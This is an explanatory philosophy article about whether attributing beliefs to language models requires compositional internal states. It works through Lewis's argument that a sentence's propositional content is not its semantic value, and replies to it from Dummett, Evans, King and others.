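# Whether attributing beliefs to language models requires compositional internal states

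## What does it mean to ask whether belief needs compositional internal states?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and their users often say that the model knows or believes something. A claim that a system believes a given proposition is called a belief attribution. Philosophers disagree about whether such claims are ever literally true of a language model, and about what would have to go on inside a model for one to be true. Much of the second disagreement is about structure. English sentences are made of words that recur in new combinations. Some philosophers think that a believer's internal states must be similarly made of parts that stand for things or properties and recombine from one belief to the next. Others think that a system could have many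 beliefs without such parts.

For example, a user asks a model for the capital of France, and it writes "Paris". When asked, it restates this fact in other words and then in German. When the user mentions a friend with a new job at an embassy in the French capital, the model infers that the friend will be working in Paris. When the user suggests that Lyon is the capital, the model corrects the mistake. The user concludes that the model believes Paris is the capital of France.

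A user who says that a language model believes Paris is the capital of France may be claiming only that the model's answers follow a pattern that will hold up under further questions. The user may also be claiming that some state inside the model carries this information and produces the answers. A stronger claim is that this state has separate parts for Paris, France and the relation between a capital and its country, and that the model uses the same part for Paris when it deals with the Eiffel Tower or the Seine. The question is whether attributing the belief commits the user to this last claim.

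### Beliefs and their contents

Philosophers use "belief" for anything a person takes to be the case, whether or not the person is thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers treat belief as a *propositional attitude*, a state that relates a subject to a proposition and that English reports with a "that" clause. People can have different attitudes to the same proposition. A schoolchild may believe that Paris is the capital of France, a quiz contestant may hope that it is, and a sceptic may doubt it.

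A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it is what is primarily true or false. A German speaker and an English speaker can believe the same thing but express it in different sentences, which is one reason not to identify what they believe with any sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) reports wide agreement that propositions play these roles, but much less agreement about what kind of thing propositions are.

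On one account, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things could have been. The proposition that Paris is the capital of France is the set of all worlds in which it is. That set includes the actual world and excludes worlds in which Lyon became the capital. Equivalently, the proposition is a function that takes each world to "true" or "false". The American philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, whose work influenced much of this debate, both understood propositions this way.

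On the rival account, a proposition is a structured entity with constituents, much as a sentence has words. The proposition about Paris might contain Paris, France and the relation of a capital to its country, in a fixed arrangement. One could identify these constituents from the proposition itself, but not from a set of worlds, because its only members are worlds and nothing in it corresponds to "Paris" or "capital".

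The first account has a well-known problem. If two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, they express the same proposition. Mathematical truths hold in every world, so they all express one proposition, the set of all worlds, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 already believes that there is no greatest natural number. This problem led many philosophers to adopt structured propositions. George Bealer takes a position in between. He holds that propositions have no parts, but he associates each one with a "decomposition tree" that shows how logical operations generate it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper about explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes, Chalmers (2025) begins with structured propositions but allows that sets of worlds may better fit the contents of map-like states.

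The word "belief" also covers two things that are easy to confuse: the content, which is the proposition someone believes, and the state of believing it. The content can be true and can contradict other contents. The state is a physical or computational condition of the believer that carries the content, and it has a location, a cause and effects. States built very differently can carry the same content, just as the same train timetable can be printed on paper or stored as bits on a phone.

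### The composition principle

People understand sentences that they have never met before. Linguists and philosophers of language usually explain this by the composition principle: the values of the immediate parts of a complex expression, and the way the parts fit together, determine the value of the whole. In "Book thieves steal", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), the immediate parts are "book thieves" and "steal", while "book" is only a part of a part. More formally, for every rule *F* that builds an expression out of simpler ones there must be an operation *G* on values such that

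value(*F*(e₁, …, eₖ)) = *G*(value(e₁), …, value(eₖ)).

A grammar for English must assign each expression a *semantic value*, and these values must satisfy this equation and determine when sentences are true. The equation implies that swapping expressions with the same semantic value inside a longer expression never changes the longer one's value. So if a swap does change it, the two expressions have different semantic values, whatever else they share.

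"Not" and "and" are the easiest cases. Suppose there were only four possible worlds, which differ in the capitals of France and Germany: Paris and Berlin in world 1, Paris and Bonn in world 2, Lyon and Berlin in world 3, and Lyon and Bonn in world 4. Let the value of a sentence be the set of worlds in which it is true. "Paris is the capital of France" then has the value {1, 2}, and "Bonn is the capital of Germany" has {2, 4}. "Not" turns a set of worlds into the set of all the other worlds, so "Bonn is not the capital of Germany" has {1, 3}. "And" turns two sets into the set of worlds they share, so "Paris is the capital of France and Bonn is not the capital of Germany" has {1}.

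The calculation needed only the two simple sentences' sets of worlds. So for "not" and "and", a set of worlds could be both the proposition a sentence expresses and its semantic value. Lewis's reasons for denying that this works in general come from other expressions, such as "somewhere".

### Three things that might compose

The sentence about Paris and Bonn helps to separate three claims that share the word "compositional". The first claim is that the sentence's semantic value comes from the values of its parts, by way of "and" and "not". This is a claim about English, so it doesn't depend on who utters the sentence.

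Another concerns the contents of beliefs. Suppose that a historian believes what the sentence expresses. On the structured account, what she believes has a structure that mirrors the sentence. On the other account, it is the set {1}, which does not record the steps that led to it. "Berlin is the capital of Germany and Lyon is not the capital of France" also yields {1}. With more cities as possible capitals, those two sentences would have different sets, but the historian's sentence would still share its set with "It is not the case that either Paris is not the capital of France or Bonn is the capital of Germany". On a weaker reading, contents compose so long as the contents of the two halves determine the content of the whole. Sets of worlds meet that condition here, since {1} is the overlap of {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

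The remaining claim concerns the internal states of the historian or a model. Such states are compositional if they have recurring parts that stand for things or properties, if those parts recombine, and if the parts make a systematic causal difference to what the system does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief describes an organism whose states are not compositional. One detector has the function of entering state alpha when P is true, and a separate detector has the function of entering state beta when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have nothing important in common except what they indicate in the outside world, and neither is a component of the other. If P is that Paris is the capital of France and Q is that Bonn is not the capital of Germany, the organism has one inner state for the first half of the historian's sentence and another for the whole sentence,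 and the two states share no part. Conceivably, all of a creature's beliefs could be like this.

None of the three claims obviously entails another. Alpha and beta would still be unstructured states, however richly structured their contents were. Conversely, a machine could store information in strings of recombinable symbols even if the content of each string were just an unstructured set of possible worlds.

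A system can also have compositional language without compositional internal states, or the reverse. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recall Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies in a giant database of all possible exchanges. The machine prints English sentences with compositional meanings, but it selects them by matching whole strings. An animal that navigated by an inner map with movable parts would have recombinable internal states but no sentences. Complex content doesn't require compositional language either, since a ship's codebook can pair a message of any complexity with a single flag that has no meaningful parts.

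These cases show only that the claims are logically distinct. Someone may still argue that one of them best explains facts about another. Philosophers argue this way when they infer a language of thought (a system of sentence-like inner representations) from the range of thoughts that people can have.

### Output and internal state in a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first converts each token into a vector, that is, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer a mechanism called attention mixes into each token's vector some information from other tokens in the text, weighted by relevance, so that the vector at "France" can come to reflect the earlier word "capital". At the end the network computes, for every token in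 the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

If all goes well, "Paris" receives a high probability. The system produces whole answers by repeatedly selecting a token, adding it to the text and running the procedure on the longer text.

The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. Millière and Buckner explain that training sets these weights in two stages. In the first, the network learns to predict the next token in a corpus that often contains trillions of words. In the second, training on curated examples of conversation and human rankings of the network's responses turns it into a usable chatbot. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use, while the activations, the values that the network computes from a prompt, change with each prompt.

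A model's outputs are the text it produces and the probabilities it assigns to next tokens. Its internal states are its weights and activations. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this text counts as output even though it feeds back into the model as input. Chalmers relates weights and activations to an older distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. His belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional because he holds it even when he is asleep, whereas a judgement he is actively making is occurrent. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones.

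The design of the network doesn't settle whether its states compose. The model starts from the same vector for the token "Paris" wherever the token occurs, but that vector represents the word rather than the city. After many layers of mixing, later activations may or may not contain anything that stands for the city and has the same function across different prompts.

### An argument that attribution does not presuppose composition

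Some philosophers would see little need to look inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head. Dispositionalists hold that the pattern of actual and potential behaviour is what is fundamental to belief.

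Representationalists require more for belief. As Friedman and Duede (2026) describe the view in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, having a propositional attitude means having a state that carries information, can have effects, has content that can be semantically evaluated, and plays a certain role in the system. This condition does not require the state to have parts. The version of representationalism that Jerry Fodor defended adds that requirement, because it takes the representations to be sentences in an inner language. Chalmers wants to use a model's internal mechanisms to find its attitudes, but he denies that this requires a language of thought.

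Another argument for the same independence starts from the nature of what is believed and takes its main premise from Lewis's *Index, Context, and Content* (1980).

1. To believe something is to stand in the attitude of belief to a proposition.
2. Propositions are not what composes in language. What composes is the semantic values of sentences, and the proposition that a sentence expresses in a context is something else.
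3. So attributing a belief to a system, which relates the system to a proposition, does not presuppose composition.
4. So a system's outputs can support the attribution of a belief without any assumption that its internal states compose.

Step 1 is the standard view of belief, step 2 is Lewis's conclusion about language, and the other two steps are inferences from them. The conclusion is compatible with a model having compositional internal states, and it leaves open how many correct answers, and of what kind, would be enough for belief. If the argument works, the user who has seen only the model's replies about France may attribute to it the belief that Paris is the capital without deciding whether any part of its internal state stands for Paris.

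## Why did Lewis hold that the propositional content of a sentence is not its semantic value?

Lewis based this claim on the view that a grammar of English should set out systematically what English speakers already know about how they communicate. He used "grammar" to mean the rules that build sentences out of words and assign semantic values. People often use sentences to tell others something they want to know, such as whether the sun is shining. This works because speakers mostly try to utter true sentences and hearers mostly trust them to. A grammar should therefore specify, for any sentence and any occasion, whether the sentence would be true if someone uttered it on that occasion.

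### The two jobs of semantic values

Lewis required only that a sentence's semantic value determine when the sentence is true and help determine the values of longer sentences that contain it. A semantic value need not be what people ordinarily call a meaning, or what they believe or assert. He used a separate term, "propositional content", for the proposition that a sentence expresses on an occasion.

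Lewis used "context" for the time, place and possible world in which a sentence is uttered. A context has countless other features, such as who is speaking, what they are pointing at and what they have said so far. The truth of "I am hungry" depends on who says it and when. So to do its first job, a semantic value must carry information about how the truth of a sentence depends on context.

The other job requires something similar, because of expressions like "somewhere". "Somewhere the sun is shining" is true in Oslo if "The sun is shining" is true with respect to Oslo, Lima or any other place. So the truth of the longer sentence depends on whether the shorter one is true at various places. Tenses change the time in the same way, since "It was raining" is true if "It is raining" is true with respect to some earlier time. "Possibly" and "necessarily" change the possible world, and "strictly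 speaking" changes the standards of precision. Lewis called this shiftiness.

A shifting expression such as "possibly" cannot operate on a truth value alone, as Ninan (2010) shows in *Semantics and the Objects of Assertion*. "Possibly" must turn a true sentence into a true one, because whatever is actual is possible. But if it turned every false sentence into a false one, nothing false could have been true, and if it turned every false sentence into a true one, even contradictions would be possible. So "possibly" has to operate on a sentence's pattern of truth values across worlds, and "somewhere" on its pattern across places.

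Lewis argued that a function from contexts to truth values cannot do both jobs, despite what he described as an apparent "happy coincidence". Such a function would determine whether a sentence is true on each occasion. It would also seem to supply the pattern that "somewhere" needs, because there are contexts in many different places.

### Why a grammar needs both contexts and indices

Suppose Ingrid is speaking in Oslo. To evaluate a sentence with "somewhere", we have to change the place and keep everything else fixed. Changing Oslo to Lima gives a combination of Lima, Ingrid as the speaker, and a moment when she is in Oslo. Nobody could utter a sentence in that situation, so the combination is not a context. A real context in Lima would have its own speaker, audience and earlier conversation.

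Lewis gave the example "If someone is speaking here, then I exist". This sentence is true in every context, since whoever utters it exists. If "forevermore" shifted only from one context to another, putting it in front of the sentence would always give a truth. But suppose Ingrid says "Forevermore, if someone is speaking here, then I will exist". People may well talk in the same room after she dies, and if they do, what she said is false. To get this result, we must evaluate the original sentence at a later time while keeping Ingrid as the speaker, although she no longer exists at that time.

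Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "General Semantics"*, illustrated the point with the sentence "I was not here yesterday, and I might not have been here now". Anyone who has just arrived somewhere can say this truly. The first half requires a time when the speaker is not at that place, and the second half requires a possible world in which the speaker is not there.

An index is a list of features, such as a speaker, a time and a world, each of which can change while the others stay the same. So an index might combine a speaker with a time before the speaker's birth and a world in which the speaker never lived.

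Lewis also made a stronger claim, that no two contexts differ in only one feature. Rabern (2012), in *Monsters and communication*, a dissertation on how context affects meaning, suggests that Lewis thought changing one feature also changes others. A change of time, for example, also changes what came earlier in the conversation. Rabern doubts that this always holds, because two contexts could differ only in their time if history repeated itself exactly. He also argues that a pair of contexts might be able to replace a context and an index. The example about Ingrid does not need the stronger claim, because it requires only that shifting a feature of a context sometimes produces something that is not a context.

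In 1970 Lewis had tried something like a grammar with indices but no contexts. His indices had eight features, including the speaker, the audience and a list of indicated objects. The logician Max Cresswell objected that no list of features would be long enough. The truth of "They're playing the national anthem" depends on a country, and the truth of "The gods are angry" depends on a religion. Stalnaker's *Pragmatics* (1970) has a similar example. Someone who knew when each person who ever lived was having a good time still couldn't tell whether the remark "Everybody is having a good time" was true or false without knowing which party the speaker meant.

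A context solves this problem without a list. Given a world, a time and a speaker, the place is wherever the speaker is at that time, and the relevant party is the one the conversation has been about. Rabern points out that this is a practical reason for using contexts, since it doesn't prove that a sufficiently long list is impossible. Lewis presented the shortage of features as a difficulty while grammars remain unfinished.

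Lewis concluded that a grammar needs both contexts and indices. Its basic relation is that sentence *s* is true at context *c* at index *i*. The context supplies the open-ended range of features that can affect truth, and the index lists only the shiftable ones, which Lewis hoped would be few. A sentence standing alone is evaluated at the index whose features match the context, which he called the original index. He called all others shifted indices. Truth in a context is truth at the original index. Shifted indices matter only because the truth of a long sentence at its original index can depend on the truth of its parts at shifted ones.

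### The argument in a small model

A model with two possible worlds and two places is enough to show how contents differ from semantic values. In world w1 the sun shines only in Oslo, and in world w2 it shines only in Lima. The world and the place are the only shiftable features, so there are four indices: (w1, Oslo), (w1, Lima), (w2, Oslo) and (w2, Lima). The context *c* is Ingrid speaking in Oslo in w1.

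"The sun is shining" is true at an index if the sun is shining at the index's place in the index's world, so it is true at (w1, Oslo) and (w2, Lima) and false at the other two. "The sun is shining in Oslo" already specifies a place, so its truth doesn't depend on the place in the index. It is true at both indices that contain w1 and false at both that contain w2.

To obtain the content of a sentence in *c*, Lewis took the index of the context, here (w1, Oslo), and shifted only the world:

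content of *s* in *c* = {*w* : *s* is true at *c* at the index of *c* with its world changed to *w*}.

Both of Ingrid's sentences are true at (w1, Oslo) and false at (w2, Oslo), the only two pairs that matter for their content, so both have the content {w1}. This fits how people ordinarily think of the information in such remarks. Whichever sentence Ingrid says, a hearer who trusts her learns that it is sunny in Oslo and concludes that w1 is the actual world. A cousin in Lima who wanted to pass this on would have to use the sentence that names Oslo. If the cousin said only "The sun is shining", the place would be fixed at Lima, and the content would be {w2}, which is false in w1.

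Adding "somewhere" to the front of each sentence gives a new sentence that is true at an index if the original is true at some index with the same world. "Somewhere the sun is shining" is true at all four indices, because each world has a sunny city, so its content is {w1, w2}. "Somewhere the sun is shining in Oslo" sounds odd, because "somewhere" adds nothing, but it is true at the same indices as "The sun is shining in Oslo", so its content is still {w1}.

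If contents composed, "somewhere" would correspond to an operation *G* that takes the content of a sentence to the content of the longer sentence. *G*({w1}) would have to be {w1, w2} for the sentence without "in Oslo" and {w1} for the sentence with it. No function can return two different results for the same argument, so *G* cannot exist. Semantic values must obey the composition principle and contents do not, so contents are not semantic values.

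The argument also works with more ordinary sentences than the one about Oslo. Rabern discusses a pair that the logician Hans Kamp made prominent, "It is raining" and "It is raining now". Ingrid expresses the same content with either, namely the set of worlds in which it is raining at the moment she speaks. But "It will always be the case that it is raining" is a forecast of endless rain, whereas "It will always be the case that it is raining now" is not a forecast, because "now" still refers to the moment of utterance.

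Functions from indices to truth values do compose. Like a set of worlds, such a function can also be written as a set, in this case the set of indices at which the sentence is true. "Somewhere" then has a definite operation on these sets:

*V* becomes {(*w*, *p*) : (*w*, *p*′) is in *V* for some place *p*′}.

This operation maps the set {(w1, Oslo), (w2, Lima)} to the set of all four indices and leaves {(w1, Oslo), (w1, Lima)} unchanged. "Not" and "and" work as they did for sets of worlds.

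Four indices allow 2⁴ = 16 different semantic values, while two worlds allow only 2² = 4 contents. To get from a value to the content in *c*, one discards the two indices that contain Lima and keeps the worlds of whatever is left. Each content therefore comes from four values. English has a sentence for each of the four values that yield {w1}:

| Sentence | Indices at which it is true | Content in *c* | Content with "somewhere" applied to the whole |
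|---|---|---|---|
| The sun is shining | (w1, Oslo), (w2, Lima) | {w1} | {w1, w2} |
| The sun is shining in Oslo | (w1, Oslo), (w1, Lima) | {w1} | {w1} |
| The sun is shining and the sun is shining in Oslo | (w1, Oslo) | {w1} | {w1} |
| The sun is shining or the sun is shining in Oslo | (w1, Oslo), (w1, Lima), (w2, Lima) | {w1} | {w1, w2} |

"Somewhere" depends on the sentence's truth value at indices whose location is Lima, and the content no longer contains that information. This is why a sentence's semantic value determines its content in a context, but not the reverse. Lewis thought this one-way relation was all anyone should want. People utter words with certain semantic values in order to express certain contents, so a sentence's value must determine its content in a context, but the two need not be identical.

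### The substitution test

The argument about "somewhere" tested contents by substitution. If values compose, replacing a part with another of equal value never changes the value of the whole. Pagin and Westerståhl prove the converse in their article *Compositionality*, assuming that the parts of meaningful expressions are themselves meaningful.

For the converse, suppose that replacing a part with another of equal value never changes the value of the whole. Then for any grammatical rule *F* that builds complex expressions, we can define a matching operation *G* on values. Given values *m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, choose any expressions e₁, …, eₖ that have these values and that *F* can combine into something meaningful, and let *G*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ) be the value of *F*(e₁, …, eₖ). If no such expressions exist, *G* can be left undefined for those values. By assumption, any other suitable expressions with the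 same values would give the same result, so *G* is a well-defined function and the values compose.

So a single bad exchange refutes compositionality, and an assignment of values with no bad exchanges is compositional. Compositionality by itself therefore requires little. An assignment meets the test if every expression has the same value, since no exchange changes anything, or if every expression has a different value, since there are no exchanges to make. Yli-Vakkuri (2013), in *Propositions and Compositionality*, mentions the case in which each expression is its own value, which is compositional but uninformative about English. Contents lie between these extremes and fail the test, because Ingrid's two sentences have the same content, but adding "somewhere" to each produces sentences with different contents.

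A defender of contents might weaken the composition principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a local principle, which mentions only immediate parts, from a global one, which lets the value of a whole depend on its entire structure and on all its parts at any depth. Contents could satisfy the global principle in Ingrid's case, because only one of her sentences contains "in Oslo". Lewis's principle is the local one, and a reason to want it is that the weaker principles make a language harder to explain. In the weakest version that Pagin and Westerståhl consider, the value of a sentence depends on its individual words and the construction as a whole, so speakers would have to learn the effects of infinitely many complex constructions one by one.

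Another response is to split the grammatical rule for "somewhere" in two, so that one rule attaches it to sentences that name a place and another attaches it to the rest. Each rule would have its own operation on contents, which would remove the conflict. Yli-Vakkuri shows that this strategy is too permissive. He invents a word, "znot", that reverses the truth value of sentences beginning with a vowel and does nothing to the others. The values do not compose if there is one rule for adding "znot", but they do if a theorist stipulates a separate rule for each kind of sentence. Since such stipulations can rescue any assignment of values, the composition principle has substance only if there are facts about how English builds its sentences. Anyone who splits the rule for "somewhere" therefore needs evidence that English has two.

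### Three options and an escape route

The relation "true at context *c* at index *i*" does not determine which object to call the semantic value of a sentence. Lewis considered two options and argued that nothing important depends on the choice. "The sun is shining here" illustrates the difference between them. If Ingrid utters it in Oslo, it is true at both indices that contain w1, since "here" refers to Oslo whatever place the index contains. If her cousin utters it in Lima, it is true at both indices that contain w2.

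On one option, the sentence has a different semantic value in each of these contexts, and each value is a function from indices to truth values. Lewis called such values "variable but simple". On the other option, the sentence has the same semantic value everywhere, and this value is a function from pairs of a context and an index to truth values. He called these values "constant but complicated". In the small model, a constant value is a table with a row for every context and a column for every index, and a simple value is one row of that table. Anyone who has all the rows has the table, and anyone who has the table can read off a row:

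simple value of *s* in *c*, applied to *i* = constant value of *s*, applied to (*c*, *i*).

Because each option converts easily into the other, Lewis saw no serious question about which is correct. On either option, contents are not semantic values, because even a single row of the table has an entry for (w1, Lima), and a set of worlds does not.

Lewis also rejected a simpler "zeroth" option, in which truth depends on a single point that serves as both context and index. If the points are contexts, they do not allow the shifts that "somewhere" and "forevermore" require, and if they are lists of features, they leave out most of what context contributes to truth.

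A theorist could still insist that contents are semantic values by denying that "The sun is shining" is a part of "Somewhere the sun is shining". On this view, what follows "somewhere" only looks and sounds like a sentence. Lewis called it a schmentence and suggested writing it without a capital letter or a full stop. The semantic value of the schmentence "the sun is shining" is a function from indices to truth values. A further rule turns the schmentence into the genuine sentence "The sun is shining.", whose semantic value is the set {w1}. Genuine sentences are then never parts of longer sentences, so one can never be substituted for another inside a longer sentence, and contents pass the substitution test automatically.

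Lewis called this victory "both cheap and pointless" and set schmentences aside. The grammar still relies on functions from indices to truth values for all its composition, but now assigns them to expressions that are indistinguishable from sentences instead of to sentences. Rabern agrees that content and semantic value are then identical in name only, although the syntactic claim could turn out to be right. Later defenders of the identity have argued for versions of that claim on linguistic grounds.

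### Stalnaker's propositions and Kaplan's contents

When Lewis wrote, two influential accounts already used an intermediate object to get from sentences to truth values. In Stalnaker's account, a sentence and a context determine a proposition, and the proposition and a possible world determine a truth value. Stalnaker acknowledged that it would be simpler to merge contexts and worlds and drop the propositions, which he called "middlemen". He kept propositions because they are what people believe, assert, ask about and wish for.

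In one of Lewis's examples, a man called O'Leary asks someone whether they are going to a party, and the other person answers, "Yes, I'm going." The question contains "you" and the answer contains "I", but the answer is appropriate because it affirms the proposition O'Leary asked about. In another example, O'Leary remarks at the party that he didn't have to be there. The sentence "I am here" is true whenever anyone utters it, so his remark would be false if it were about whether that sentence is true in different contexts. The remark is true because it concerns the proposition that O'Leary is at the party, which is false in many worlds.

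Lewis accepted that propositions have this kind of interest, and his definition of content yields the propositions Stalnaker wanted. He also noted that Stalnaker had never claimed that propositions compose. He objected only that Stalnaker did not discuss the values that do compose, which could give readers the impression that one simple object is both the propositional content and the semantic value. Stalnaker's examples count against the merged scheme, but they give no reason to prefer variable semantic values to constant ones, since propositions can be recovered from either.

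David Kaplan, an American philosopher and logician, did assign both roles to one object. In his work on words like "I" and "now", the content of a sentence in a context is both what the speaker says and what expressions such as "possibly" operate on. Because English seems to have expressions that shift times and places as well as worlds, Kaplan's contents have to be functions from indices that include all three. At least for expressions of this kind, these contents compose for the same reason that Lewis's semantic values do. However, Rabern argues that variable binding in Kaplan's own formal language violates the composition principle.

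Contents of this kind make poor objects of belief. In *c*, the Kaplan-style content of "The sun is shining" is the set {(w1, Oslo), (w2, Lima)}, which does not settle whether Oslo or Lima is sunny. Suppose Ingrid in Oslo and her cousin in Lima both accept the sentence in w1. Their sentences have the same content on this account, yet Ingrid is right about the weather and her cousin is wrong. A content that also varied with standards of precision would be even less like what people ordinarily tell one another. Kaplan appealed to the everyday notion of what someone says, but Lewis replied that this phrase can mean a proposition, the speaker's exact words, or many things in between.

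Ninan concludes more generally that a sentence's semantic value and what people assert with it might coincide but need not. The semantic value depends on which shifting expressions the language has, while what people assert depends on the nature of thought and communication. One can also accept the semantic theory without accepting Lewis's definition of content. A philosopher who thinks that people assert things whose truth changes over time could instead define content by holding the place fixed and letting both the world and the time vary.

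By 1983 Lewis had come to think that the objects of attitudes such as belief are in general properties rather than propositions. For example, if Lothario does not realise that he is Lothario, striving to find something himself may differ from striving for Lothario to find it. Lewis identified these properties with sets of contexts, where each context is a momentary stage of a possible speaker.

Content and semantic value still differ if the content of a sentence is the set of contexts in which it is true. "The sun is shining" and "The sun is shining here" then have the same content, because both are true in exactly the contexts in sunny places. But "Somewhere the sun is shining" is true in every context in the model, while "Somewhere the sun is shining here" is true only in the sunny ones. So content defined this way also fails the substitution test.

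Lewis's argument concerns what a grammar must assign to sentences to specify correctly the contexts in which they are true. He held that grammars could do this equally well with different kinds of semantic values, or even by dividing sentences into different parts. He allowed that one kind of value might fit a future psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language, better than another, but he declined to speculate about which. His argument therefore leaves open what happens in a speaker's head, and it is a separate question whether the argument implies anything about a believer's internal states.

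## Do the replies to Lewis's argument defeat it?

Like Lewis, the British philosopher Michael Dummett separated what people assert with a sentence from what the sentence contributes to longer ones. He called these the sentence's *assertoric content* and its *ingredient sense*. According to Rabern (2017), in *A bridge from semantic value to content*, Dummett based this distinction on the nature of assertion. He argued in 1959 that the point of an assertion is to rule out possibilities, so an assertion divides all possible situations into those it excludes and the rest. "The king of France is bald" and "There is exactly one king of France and he is bald" exclude the same situations. But if France has no king, putting "not" in front of the second sentence gives a truth, which apparently doesn't happen with the first. Dummett concluded that a sentence can fail to be true in more than one way,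 and that this affects longer sentences without affecting what people assert.

A later example of Dummett's is closer to Lewis's. Suppose there are only two days, and Ingrid is in Oslo today and will be in Lima tomorrow. It rains in Oslo on both days and never in Lima. Today she can say "It is raining here" or "It is raining where I am", and her hearers learn the same thing from either. But when we evaluate the sentences as of tomorrow, "here" still refers to Oslo, while "where I am" refers to Lima.

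| Sentence, as Ingrid says it today | Evaluated today | Evaluated tomorrow | With "always" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining here | true | true | true |
| It is raining where I am | true | false | false |

The sentences have the same assertoric content and different ingredient senses, because the truth of a sentence with "always" depends on both days.

Gareth Evans applied the distinction to names. Suppose we use "Julius" to name whoever invented the zip. Anyone who knows this learns the same thing from "Julius is Whitcomb Judson" as from "The inventor of the zip is Whitcomb Judson". If Judson was the inventor, "Necessarily, Julius is Whitcomb Judson" is true, because the name refers to the same man in every possible world, but "Necessarily, the inventor of the zip is Whitcomb Judson" is false, because someone else could have invented it. Evans held that the two sentences without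 "necessarily" still have the same content. Jason Stanley later used this idea to defend the theory that a name has the same content as a description, against Saul Kripke's objection that names and descriptions behave differently in sentences about what is possible or necessary.

Evans and Stanley went further than Lewis. On Lewis's main definition, the content of a sentence is a set of worlds, and the two sentences about Judson have different sets.

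### Quantifiers in place of operators

Lewis assumed that "somewhere" and the tenses attach to a complete sentence and shift a feature of the index. Jeffrey King denied this in 2003. Glanzberg and King restate and extend his reply in *Binding, Compositionality, and Semantic Values*. They defend what they call the classical picture, on which a sentence's semantic value in a context is the proposition it expresses there.

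In King's analysis, a sentence contains hidden variables for times, and tenses are quantifiers that bind them. A quantifier is an expression like "some" or "every", and it binds a variable when it says how many values of that variable the rest of the sentence must hold for. "Maggie was happy" then has the underlying form

∃*t* (*t* < *t*\* and Maggie be happy at *t*),

or "there is a time *t* before *t*\* at which Maggie is happy". The term *t*\* refers to the time of utterance, and no quantifier can bind it. Since times now appear in the sentence itself, the index does not need a time for the tense to shift.

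King treats places similarly. In the small model, the sun shines only in Oslo in world w1 and only in Lima in world w2, and Ingrid is speaking in Oslo in w1. Let *l*\* refer to the place of utterance. Her sentences then have the following forms and contents:

| Sentence | Underlying form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| The sun is shining | the sun is shining at *l*\* | {w1} |
| Somewhere the sun is shining | ∃*l* (the sun is shining at *l*) | {w1, w2} |
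| The sun is shining in Oslo | the sun is shining in Oslo | {w1} |
| Somewhere the sun is shining in Oslo | ∃*l* (the sun is shining in Oslo) | {w1} |

The contents are the same as on Lewis's account, and the analysis also explains why the last sentence sounds odd, since its quantifier has no variable to bind. But "The sun is shining" is no longer a part of "Somewhere the sun is shining", because the short sentence contains *l*\* and the clause inside the long one contains *l*. So Lewis's pair of sentences does not show that replacing a part with another of equal value can change the value of the whole. If the same treatment works for standards of precision, only worlds are left in the index. A function from indices to truth values is then a function from worlds to truth values, which is a proposition.

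Most of the evidence for this analysis concerns tense. In the 1970s the linguist Barbara Partee observed that tenses behave like pronouns. "She" can refer to someone the speaker is pointing at, refer back to someone already mentioned, or vary with a quantifier such as "every girl". Similarly, "I didn't turn the stove off" is about a particular past time. In "Sheila had a party last Friday and Sam got drunk", the second verb refers back to the time of the party, and in "Whenever John came in, Sue left", the time of leaving varies with the time of arrival. "Every fugitive is now in jail" is naturally about people who used to be fugitives, which an operator on whole sentences can't easily explain because "fugitive" is only a noun.

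Glanzberg and King do not consider this evidence decisive, because Cresswell showed that a language with enough operators can express anything that quantifiers over times can. They also accept that a language could have worked as Lewis described, but they think natural languages do not work that way.

Ninan points out that moving times out of the index does not by itself make semantic values propositions of the traditional kind. One could replace *t*\* with an ordinary variable and bind it at the top of the sentence. The index would still contain only a world, but the semantic value of "Elliot danced" would be true at some times and false at others. Glanzberg and King reply that King claimed only that his analysis allows semantic values to be propositions. They argue that we should then identify the two because doing so makes the theory simpler. A theory that separates them also has to say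 how hearers get from the semantic value to the proposition, and whether the rule for doing so is part of the grammar.

### The problem of variables

The clause that King puts under "somewhere", "the sun is shining at *l*", is an open formula, which means that it has a free variable. It has no truth value until an *assignment*, a function that gives each variable a value, supplies a place for *l*. If *l* is the only variable, the small model has two assignments, one for Oslo and one for Lima. The clause is true at w1 if *l* is Oslo and at w2 if *l* is Lima. These are the same two combinations of world and place that made up the semantic value of "The sun is shining" in Lewis's grammar. King has moved the place from the index to the assignment, but the truth of the sentence with "somewhere" still depends on both combinations.

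Rabern and Yli-Vakkuri have each used quantifiers to argue for Lewis's conclusion. Yli-Vakkuri's proof requires a second variable. Suppose the current assignment gives Oslo to both *l*₁ and *l*₂. "The sun is shining at *l*₁" and "The sun is shining at *l*₂" then express the same proposition, {w1}. Now put "for some *l*₁" in front of each. The first becomes true in any world with a sunny city, so it expresses {w1, w2}. The second still expresses {w1}, because the quantifier does not affect *l*₂. So substituting one sentence for another that expresses the same proposition can again change the proposition expressed by the whole, this time without any operators on times or places.

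What does compose is a function *V* from assignments to propositions. "For some *l*₁" turns *V* into a new function *V*′, where

*V*′(*g*) is the set of worlds that belong to *V*(*h*) for some assignment *h* that differs from *g* at most in the value of *l*₁.

The two open clauses have different functions, since one depends on *l*₁ and the other on *l*₂. But such a function is not a proposition, because it has a truth value at a world only relative to an assignment.

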